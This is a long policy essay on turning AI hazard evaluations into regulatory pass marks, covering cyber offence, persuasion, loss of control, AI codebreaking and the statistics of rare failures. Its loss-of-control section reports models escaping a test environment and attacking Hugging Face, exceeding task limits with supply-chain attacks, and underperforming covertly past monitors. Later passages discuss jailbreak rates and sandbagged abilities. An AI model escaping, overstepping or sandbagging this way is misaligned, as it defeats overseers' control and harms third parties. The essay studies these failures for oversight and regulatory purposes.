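One possible rule is that a model has the dangerous ability if it breaks into a hardened network, with no planted route, in at least one run out of ten. The threshold is low because trying again is cheap. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, an attacker who succeeded once in ten attempts would pay about $1,700 per success. Both Astra models would far exceed the one-in-ten threshold, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not reach it.

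Other tests would be harder to turn into a rule. The security company Irregular gives models real software and hardware to attack, in challenges sorted by difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none at the "elite" level. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels do not seem to reflect what is difficult for a model, and a pass mark tied to one level could be misleading.

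Public benchmarks have a different weakness, which is that a model may have seen the test material during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated for this reason. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then remembered another and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. A regulator would need to refresh its own tests in the same way.

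The safeguards need a separate pass mark. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also runs a tougher test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt by an attacker with a given budget. The pass mark should take that form, and testers should apply it to the whole product, including the filters and account monitoring that these figures leave out.

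Security staff need to find flaws in their own systems, so the rule should not require the model to refuse every request for hacking help. OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version of its model, so the rule would also have to cover who gets approval.

The entry goes out of date. The Institute expected its range to last much longer, and every leading model may soon be able to beat it. The meaning of "hardened" will also change as companies use AI to repair their systems. A regulator would need a steady supply of new networks, each of which might take months to build and be useful for only one test.

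### Harmful manipulation

One scenario for manipulation is a political campaign that uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters. Researchers can test part of this by randomly assigning people to talk to a model or not, then comparing their opinions. Hong and colleagues cite political persuasion as a subject on which randomised trials have already been highly informative.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), one of the largest studies of AI persuasion, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%. Using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less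 accurate.

These experiments are well designed for measuring persuasion. They also show why a regulator shouldn't test only the model as released. If the released version shifts opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale, a campaign that retrained it could shift them by about 9.

A rule could set a limit of, say, 5 points. But a model that persuaded smokers to quit, or people to stop believing a false rumour, might exceed that limit, while one that told ineffective lies would pass. A regulator can't tell from the size of the change whether the model deceived anyone or whether the new opinion is worse than the old one. To settle the second question, it would have to decide which political opinions are harmful, and it should not have that power.

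A model that changes people's answers in a survey may still have little effect on an election, because the damage depends as much on how many voters it reaches as on how persuasive it is. Suppose a campaign gets 10% of voters to talk to its model, and 5% of those switch from one candidate to the other. The switchers are 0.5% of all voters, enough to change the gap between the candidates by one percentage point. If only 1% of voters agree to talk, the gap changes by a tenth of a point. Experiments pay people to take part, so they cannot measure how many would talk to the model without being paid.

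The Code of Practice also covers people who make high-stakes decisions, and tests on them would be even harder. Researchers could hardly recruit enough ministers or generals for a randomised trial, and students playing those roles might respond differently.

A threshold based on deception would be more promising. Testers could ask the model to run a campaign based on false claims, check how often it agrees, and count the false statements it makes. The threshold would still be arbitrary, and the test would miss campaigns that mislead people with carefully selected facts. For now, it would be reasonable to require developers to run persuasion experiments and publish the results, without making a model's release depend on them.

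### Loss of control

For loss of control, the scenario is a model that exceeds its authority and resists correction, perhaps while doing ordinary work on a company's computers. OpenAI's models did some of this in July, when they escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. (Automated AI research, which METR's template includes under this hazard, would need a separate row because its tests measure the pace of progress.)

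The main tests measure propensity. Testers give a model a task and an opportunity to break the rules, such as access to a system it has no permission to use, and count how often it breaks them. Developers can also simulate everyday work and look for misbehaviour. OpenAI did this with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

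Independent testers, however, found that Astra went beyond the limits of its assignments, Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This does not contradict OpenAI's result, because a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be unsafe. For the same reason, a standard such as "half as many violations as the last model" would be inadequate.

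The tests are also less trustworthy than those for the other hazards. OpenAI warns that finding no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model may recognise the test. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform secretly, the company's monitors often missed the underperformance, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

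People agree least on a pass mark for models that exceed their authority, because they disagree about what to count. Deleting the wrong folder and copying itself to an outside server would both qualify, but a single limit for both would make no sense. Cyber offence is easier to score because everyone can at least see whether the model got into the network.

Even with an agreed definition, the tolerable rate of violations is unclear. One serious violation in 100,000 tasks would still mean 100 a day for a developer whose models carry out 10 million tasks a day. Some people would accept that if monitoring caught nearly all of them, while others would accept none because a single escape might be irreversible. Reliability engineers settle similar questions with records of past accidents, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to use in estimating how often a small violation leads to one.

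A regulator could still require developers to act on bad results. If a model tried to get around an explicit security restriction in tasks the developer had not seen, the developer would have to find the cause and let outsiders check the explanation before release. This rule would be useful because a failure is strong evidence of a problem. A clean result would be much weaker evidence that the model is under control, and the regulator should not describe it as proof.

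### The draft table

The numbers in these draft pass marks are starting points for argument, and the grades reflect the tests available in December 2026.

| Hazard | Draft pass mark | Is the hazard well defined? | Is the test valid? | Is the pass mark defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Below the 80th percentile of experts on an unseen virology test; otherwise, no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of skilled attack | Yes | Partly: it measures knowledge well and success in a laboratory poorly, and largely neglects chemistry | Partly: reasonable for deciding who needs safeguards, but the number of hours is a guess |
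| Cyber offence | Breaks into an unseen hardened network in fewer than one run in ten; otherwise, safeguards withstand every attempt within a set budget | Yes, if the rule fixes the starting point and the defences | Mostly: it tests a real attack, but without defenders | Yes for requiring safeguards; not yet for a ban |
| Harmful manipulation | None; publish persuasion experiments and rates of false claims | Poorly | Yes for changes of opinion, no for harm | No |
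| Loss of control | No attempt to get around an explicit restriction in unseen tasks; otherwise, an outside check of the cause before release | Partly | Weakly: the model may behave differently when tested | Only as a reason to investigate, not as proof of safety |

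## Hazards that are not on the list

The draft table has four rows because the EU's Code of Practice names four hazards. A common argument against relying on any such list runs as follows:

1. A table covers only the hazards its authors foresaw.
2. People will find uses for a general-purpose model that nobody foresaw.
3. Some of those uses will cause serious harm.
4. Therefore some serious hazards will have no entry.

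People often leave out the third step, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The first premise is roughly right, but authors may foresee a hazard and still leave it out because it falls outside the purpose of the table. They may also write a heading, such as "cyber offence", that is broad enough to cover hazards they never imagined, and then attach a test that doesn't measure those hazards.

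The second premise has good support. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developer cannot work through the uses one by one. New abilities can also appear quickly. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that within one year, language models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years.

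For the argument to hold, the third premise has to be true of only a few serious uses, and codebreaking is a good candidate. The premise isn't true of most surprising uses, which are harmless. A safeguard for one hazard can also stop another. Protection against theft, for example, keeps a model away from thieves whatever they planned to do with it.

### An ability that network tests would miss

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Digital signatures let a browser check that a website is authentic. HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack in about 60 hours.

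Claude Mythos found a way to exploit a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that finding such a symmetry efficiently would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether this was possible. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as before. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

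Nobody had deployed HAWK, but the next announcement concerned algorithms in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. British officials had already confirmed the discovery and agreed that there was no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

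According to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts had said on December 3 that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. The joint statement confirms that the weaknesses are real, but outsiders still cannot judge how practical an attack would be.

An entry for cyber offence that relied on tests on simulated networks would probably not have caught this ability. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, in tests in April, the same model solved 73% of expert-level challenges that involve exploiting a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag", and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. A model passes the network test by getting in, which is much easier through a weak password or a badly configured server than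 through new mathematics.

The budget was also too small. The Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for each attempt on the network. Mythos produced about a billion tokens while developing a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

The network result could still have led a regulator to require safeguards. But a filter for requests to break into computers might let through a question about symmetries in a lattice. Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards against help with new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests that they didn't consider the existing ones sufficient. The wording of a threshold can leave a similar gap. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers working exploits for unknown flaws in hardened systems, and new kinds of attack carried out from start to finish. A proof that a cipher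 is weaker than previously thought might count as neither until someone used it to build an attack.

Catching the ability would have required a test of codebreaking itself. According to Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), most earlier tests used toy ciphers or puzzles with deliberately planted weaknesses. Their own test, *CryptanalysisBench*, has 191 tasks, drawn mainly from real algorithms submitted to NIST competitions. A model must submit a working attack, which the software reruns with fresh random secrets. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 algorithms with known practical attacks, and between 6 and 12 of the 142 others at full strength. Two models independently found the same way to recover the entire key of a scheme called SpoC, an attack that Fluri and colleagues believe was previously unknown.

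Researchers had therefore thought of AI codebreaking before 2026, but they had no good test for it until Anthropic and its academic partners released this one in July, alongside the HAWK result. Before then, the table could have listed the hazard, but its evidence column would have had a gap.

Even with a perfect test, restricting one company's model would not stop another's from finding the same weaknesses, because they lie in the mathematics. The draft table has no place for this problem. The lasting remedy is to replace the algorithms, which takes years. The NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, warns that some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase (NSA, 2026). An entry for codebreaking should therefore require the developer to restrict the model and to warn the people who can replace the algorithm.

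### A known hazard outside the catastrophic lists

Companion chatbots play the part of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers them, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later brought similar cases. The hazard was therefore publicly known before the EU published its Code of Practice or California passed SB 53.

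Most lists of catastrophic risks exclude, by design, suicides linked to emotional attachment to chatbots. Under SB 53, the deaths would have to come from a single incident, so 60 separate suicides in a year would not qualify. Under the EU Code, a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, since much weaker ones can keep up an affectionate conversation. California addressed the problem in a separate law, SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, a few weeks after SB 53. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

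A separate list makes sense for companion chatbots. They have something close to an intended use, so a regulator could write an entry for them much as the FDA does for a medical device. Testers could simulate months of conversation with a distressed teenager and count how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to suggest help. Without a separate list, officials may treat the list of catastrophic hazards as complete, even though a model could pass every row of the draft table and still be unsafe for a child to talk to every night.

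### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can count the hazards that a list omits, but a record of past incidents gives a clue. I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet recorded:

*chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of incidents*

The share of recorded incidents that are the only one of their kind is a reasonable estimate of how often a new incident will be of a kind not seen before. This is because any recorded incident, if it had arrived last, would have been new in kind only if no other incident in the record was like it.

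Suppose a regulator has the following record. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of incident | Number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 45 |
| Dangerous advice | 30 |
| Attacks on software | 20 |
| Leaks of private data | 11 |
| Fake legal documents | 2 |
| Twelve other kinds, one incident each | 12 |
| Total | 120 |

The estimate is 12 ÷ 120, or 10%. Even if the regulator wrote an entry for all 17 kinds, about one in ten future incidents would have no entry. The chance that at least one of the next ten incidents would have no entry is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With only 120 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the 10% estimate is about 4% to 16%.

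The estimate depends on how finely the regulator sorts the record. If someone grouped the twelve rare incidents into three broader kinds of four each, no kind would appear exactly once, so the estimate would fall to zero. The codebreaking case shows how arbitrary the sorting can be. An automated monitor logged Anthropic's July findings as an incident or hazard in OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), although nobody had compromised a system in use. The entry would count as a new kind of incident if it were filed under "codebreaking" rather than "cyber offence", which is already familiar.

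The method fails more seriously when models' abilities change, because it assumes that the next incident will come from the same mix as earlier ones. Models that cannot break ciphers cause no codebreaking incidents, so even a very long record of their incidents would not reveal the danger from models that can. Suppose the next generation in the invented example gains an ability that causes 15% of the following year's incidents, all of a new kind. The chance that the first incident of that year is a surprise is then 15% plus a tenth of the remaining 85%, or 23.5%, which is more than double the estimate.

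The estimate also doesn't account for severity, so a new kind of spam counts as much as a new kind of weapon. A regulator could still calculate it separately for each generation of models and use it as a rough minimum. If the share of one-off incidents rose from one generation to the next, the list would probably be failing to keep up with new hazards.

### Hazards that appear only in combination

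Testing agents one at a time can miss what several can achieve together. Two of the Mythos agents working on HAWK investigated the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible. The other found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. A test of the first agent alone might have recorded a failure.

Harm can also build up when many customers rely on the same model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, the chance is one in ten. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so an assessment of one employer's software would not detect the difference.

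Some hazards combine over years. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information, hoping to read it later. The stolen data do little harm while the encryption is unbroken, but an AI model that finds a weakness in it could expose years of messages at once.

A regulator cannot test every combination of hazards. The number of pairs grows from six with four hazards to 190 with twenty, and groups of three add more. It would be more practical to test models in the arrangements that customers and attackers are likely to use, including teams of agents, and to test a few combinations drawn from plausible attacks and past accidents.

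### A duty to search for other risks

The EU Code already requires companies to look beyond its four named risks. The cryptographic findings are good evidence for such a duty, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the December weaknesses in unreleased models and could warn the US government early.

The AES work shows how easily a search can find nothing if it stops too early. Claude at first refused to engage with the problem, writing that "there's nothing easy to find". It made real progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to look for original results. A developer that stopped after the first attempt could have truthfully reported that it had searched and found nothing.

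A duty to search therefore needs a minimum effort, like the 1,000 hours of skilled attack in the draft entry for biological weapons. A regulator could require a set amount of open-ended testing that includes specialists from outside AI, and a record of what the testers tried. The HAWK and AES attacks each cost about $100,000 in model usage, which a frontier developer can easily afford, but expert time is scarcer. Although anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

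### A general duty of safety

American workplace law combines a long list of specific standards with a duty that applies when no standard does. The Congressional Research Service's *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024) explains that this "general duty clause" requires employers to protect workers from "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring people, or are likely to. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration enforces the clause, and the government must prove four things to establish a violation. A similar duty for AI developers would work much better for companion chatbots than for codebreaking.

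| What the government must prove | Companion chatbots, after the first lawsuits | Codebreaking, before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard existed | Yes, if the chatbot encouraged self-harm | Yes, if the model had the ability |
| The company or its industry recognised it | Yes | Doubtful |
| It was likely to cause death or serious harm, or did | Yes, in the worst cases | Hard to show |
| A feasible measure would have removed or greatly reduced it | Probably, such as age checks and referral to crisis services | Only partly, since other models could find the same weakness |

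The duty covers only "recognized" hazards, so it can apply to an unlisted hazard only if the hazard was already known. Courts can consider what the industry knew as well as what the employer knew. After Anthropic published the HAWK attack, other frontier developers could hardly have claimed not to know about it.

Critics say open duties are vague and hard to enforce, and OSHA's record partly supports this. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* counts about 900 citations under the clause in fiscal 2018, around 1.5% of nearly 62,000 violations, and gives the four-part test as one reason for the low number. ISHN, a safety magazine, found only 18 such citations for violence, ergonomic hazards and heat combined in 2017, a year with more than 30,000 inspections. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2022) reports that OSHA cited the clause only occasionally during the COVID-19 pandemic before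 the agency had a specific standard.

Some citations also fail. EHS Daily Advisor's *Citations Vacated as Safety Board Says General Duty Clause Used as 'Gotcha'* describes a fatal injury case in which the federal review commission threw out OSHA's citations. Commission members complained that employers cannot know their responsibilities when OSHA sets no specific standard. An AI developer accused of missing an unlisted hazard would make the same complaint, with some justification.

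But courts have enforced the clause in cases that rule-writers were unlikely to anticipate. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a citation against SeaWorld after a whale attacked a trainer. In 2020 the same court upheld one against a psychiatric hospital whose procedures did not adequately protect staff from violent patients. The law doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, although an injury makes the case easier to prove.

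Successful enforcement against an unlisted hazard can also provoke a backlash. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to exclude from its general duty clause risks that are an inherent part of professional, athletic or entertainment work. Jenner & Block's *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* traces this proposal to Judge Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in the SeaWorld case. AI companies could similarly argue that the risks of a general-purpose model are inherent and should be excluded.

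The clause may still be useful despite the low number of citations, because it applies only where no standard does, and nobody can count the employers who fixed a hazard to avoid a citation. Still, a regulator would probably use a general duty for AI sparingly, and often after someone had been hurt. The duty would also need penalties large enough to deter violations. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Workers at Risk*, an advocacy paper, argues that OSHA's fines have been so small, even after deaths, that many employers see no reason to act.

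### Who updates the list

A regulator could make a general duty less vague by listing newly recognised hazards individually, but the main difficulty is that this can be slow. The Congressional Research Service notes that OSHA typically takes longer to issue standards than the timetable in its statute, which courts do not treat as binding. OSHA can skip the normal process when workers face grave danger, but in 2022 the Supreme Court blocked its emergency rule on COVID-19 vaccination and testing. The court decided that OSHA's authority probably covered workplace safety but not "broad public health measures". A law that lets a body add AI hazards should therefore clearly state the limits of that power, or the first controversial entry may be challenged in court.

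Temporary entries would be a reasonable compromise. After the HAWK result, such a body could have required every frontier developer to run CryptanalysisBench from August, four months before the December announcement. The entry could expire after a year unless the body confirmed it through the full process, which would limit the harm from a hasty decision.

The body would also need a way to receive test results confidentially, because a model that fails a codebreaking test may produce an attack that criminals could use. The body could publish the requirement to test for codebreaking but keep the results confidential until the people who run systems that use the affected algorithm had time to replace it.

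## What a passed test does not show

When a developer passes the test required for a listed hazard, the result covers only one version of the model and the inputs that testers tried with the tools and computing time they had. Attackers may use other inputs and better tools, and the developer may update the model a month later. Running more trials of the same kind does little to address most of these differences.

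### The zero-failure bound

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 requests for dangerous help and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound. For *n* clean trials:

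*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n*

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 1,000 trials may never fail in use, but the result is also compatible with three failures in every thousand uses. Drug regulators already rely on this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

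Showing a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. That may be affordable for short questions that software can grade, but not for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on the simulated network had a median cost of $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good models. A model that fails once in ten million uses is ten times safer than the one-in-a-million standard requires, but it has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials. A regulator could instead allow one failure in about 4.7 million trials, which supports the same bound on the failure rate.

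The number of trials required should depend on the stakes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. To conclude that the model fails 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, this regulator needs 915 trials without a failure. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the number rises to about 92,000. Ordinary safety benchmarks have a few hundred to about 2,000 prompts, so they can provide useful evidence about common failures but almost none about very rare ones.

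Even these numbers assume independent trials. Test authors often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

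A rule also has to define what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for its older Claude 2 model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful, so readers cannot work out how often a user would get a harmful answer.

### Attackers choose their inputs

The zero-failure bound applies only to inputs that resemble the test inputs, but people who want a model's help with a weapon look for any input that makes it fail, whether or not it resembles those tested. The IDx-DR trial was a fair guide to the device's performance in similar clinics because patients do not try to fool it.

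An odd phrase might always switch off a model's refusals but appear in only one of every ten million ordinary requests. A test of three million randomly chosen ordinary requests would miss it about 74% of the time, and the developer could then report a failure rate below one in a million. The failure rate would still be 100% for an attacker who discovers the phrase and for everyone who reads about it online.

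An attacker without any such trick can keep trying. If a model's true failure rate equals the upper bound from *n* clean trials, an attacker who makes *n* similar attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 1,000 clean trials can't rule out that an attacker with a script will succeed within the next 1,000 attempts.

Testers can find more failures by repeating each prompt, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A prompt that gets a safe response once may get an unsafe one on the fiftieth attempt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that estimated failure rates were near zero with few samples per prompt and rose with more. Even at the setting with the least randomness, about 5.5% of responses were failures.

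In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts to a much larger number. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This improves on reporting zero failures, and some forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as were tested. But the simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from their failures.

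A better test than fixed prompts is to have skilled people attack the model and adapt as they go. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign of such attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Three independent failures cut the odds by a factor of 729, far more than a few hundred fixed prompts could.

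This arithmetic is easy to misuse. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a different expert who starts from scratch. Testers also have to measure the 90% figure, which they can do only by attacking models they already know to be unsafe. A campaign that breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, has a high success rate, but its occasional failure is weak evidence that a model is safe.

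### When testers fail to draw out an ability

A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects whenever they report finding none. Thoroughness matters even more when testing a model for dangerous abilities, because drawing one out proves that the model has it, but a tester who fails to do so may have used the wrong prompt, poor tools or too little computing time. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

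Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and testers who would detect that ability 60% of the time if it were present don't find it. The chance that the model has the ability falls only to about 29%. If the testers would have detected it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. How much a negative result lowers the chance depends on the detection rate, which developers rarely report.

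Recent experiments show how much results can change when testers try harder with the same model or give it further training.

| What testers changed | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| How the model keeps track of earlier work | GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar puzzle games | 62.7% to 98.6% |
| Two software settings | GPT-5.6 Sol on a public set of the same games | 13.3% to 38.3% |
| Computing budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Leading models on hacking tasks | Tasks of about 2 hours to about 14 hours |
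| Computing budget, from 1 million to 10 million tokens | Six models on 12 hard mathematics problems | Average gain of 11.7 points |
| Computing budget, from 16,000 to 10 million tokens | Six models on medical questions | Average gain of 0.3 points |
| Further training | OpenAI's gpt-oss on written questions about biological threats | From refusing to answer to beating the expert score |

The puzzle games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that makes models work out the rules for themselves. Its standard software lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's maker, ARC Prize, also reports results with software suited to OpenAI's model. This software preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. With it, Astra's score rose by 36 points at the same level of effort, and the cost fell from about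 $26,000 to $17,000. OpenAI had found a similar gain with an older model in July, and describes it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

Independent testing is the usual remedy for weak elicitation. It removes a company's incentive to choose gentle conditions, like the mild temperature in the nail test of the 787 battery, but outside testers still lack experience with a new model. In the ARC-AGI-3 case, the independent testers got the lower score, and the developer knew how to raise it. ARC Prize had a good reason to use identical software, which makes it easier to compare companies. But a regulator is looking for danger, so it should make the developer hand over its best settings and let outsiders improve on them.

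Computing time is a simpler problem because it depends on money. The hacking figures come from *More compute, more capability*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. They describe tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. About 8% of the Institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only by models with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. The Institute wants to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the budget until a model stops solving harder tasks. This is sensible where scores level off, but *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all ten models examined on these hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Where scores don't level off, a rule needs another stopping point, such as the most that the attacker in the scenario could plausibly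 spend.

Testers can measure their detection rate by practising on models with a hidden ability. An earlier comparison of this kind concluded that altering a model's internal signals as it runs did not work. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) overturned that conclusion with a better version of the technique, which recovered the ability in eleven password-locked models about as well as retraining did. The new version worked less well on models whose ability researchers had hidden in another way. A regulator should therefore require practice on abilities hidden in several ways, and treat the resulting detection rate as a best case, since an ability in the model being tested may be hidden differently.

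### How large a safety margin should be

Developers can also allow for what testers missed by keeping a margin between the measured ability and the dangerous level. The EU's Code of Practice requires a margin but doesn't specify its size, and Anthropic abandoned its fixed margin because it thought the science could not support one.

The results in the table support Anthropic on that point. Suppose the limit is hacking tasks that take a person ten hours. A model that manages two-hour tasks when testers have a small budget would manage tasks of about 14 hours with a larger one, so even a fivefold margin would be too small. On the medical questions, a margin of one point would have covered the average gain from extra computing. No single percentage suits both tests, so a regulator would have to set a margin for each test from measured gains.

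OpenAI did something close to this before it released gpt-oss in 2025. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should therefore cover changes that a malicious person could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company acted as an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing. The company trained the model to stop refusing requests and to search the web for biology, and gave it practice in hacking.

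Refusals fell to almost zero, and many biology scores rose. The modified model still did worse overall than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. This is much better evidence than a good score by the released version with an arbitrary allowance added, because the researchers measured how far an attacker could get.

The test covers only the attacks that OpenAI thought of, using 2025 methods. OpenAI also set the danger level, trained the model and judged the result, although SecureBio helped run some of the biology tests. A measured margin solves much of the elicitation problem when the attacker's skill and budget are known, but less of it when outsiders can keep improving the model for years.

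### A test that expired in 14 months

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a well-documented example of how quickly a hard test becomes easy, though it doesn't test for a hazard. In July 2025 the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

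Epoch released a second version of the test in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, two of which are public and do not count towards the main score, according to systems-analysis.ru. Astra's score of 97.6% therefore means it solved 40 of the other 41, so even a much stronger model could solve only one more problem than Astra.

Suppose that in July 2025 a legislature had required an outside safety evaluation for any model scoring above 50% on Tier 4. The rule would have applied to no models at first, since even GPT-5.4 Pro fell short. It would then have applied to Astra and probably every leading model after it, without helping officials decide which deserved the most attention. If the law had banned such models instead, lawmakers would have had to choose between repealing it and blocking every frontier model. Lawyers could also have argued about whether a score on the second version of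 the test counted under a law that named the first.

Tests of dangerous abilities go out of date just as fast. On the hacking test ExploitBench, OpenAI's top score rose from 78.5% to 100% between one model and the next, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. The Illinois law of July 2026 requires its first audits in 2028, about 18 months later. If lawmakers had chosen a test when they passed the law and the doubling continued at that pace, models would be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long by the time an auditor first used the test.

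An expiry date in the law would help, but nobody can predict when a test will become outdated. Only three months before its February estimate, the Institute had put the doubling time at eight months. The estimate also depends on how many tokens a model may use per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### Naming a method in place of a test

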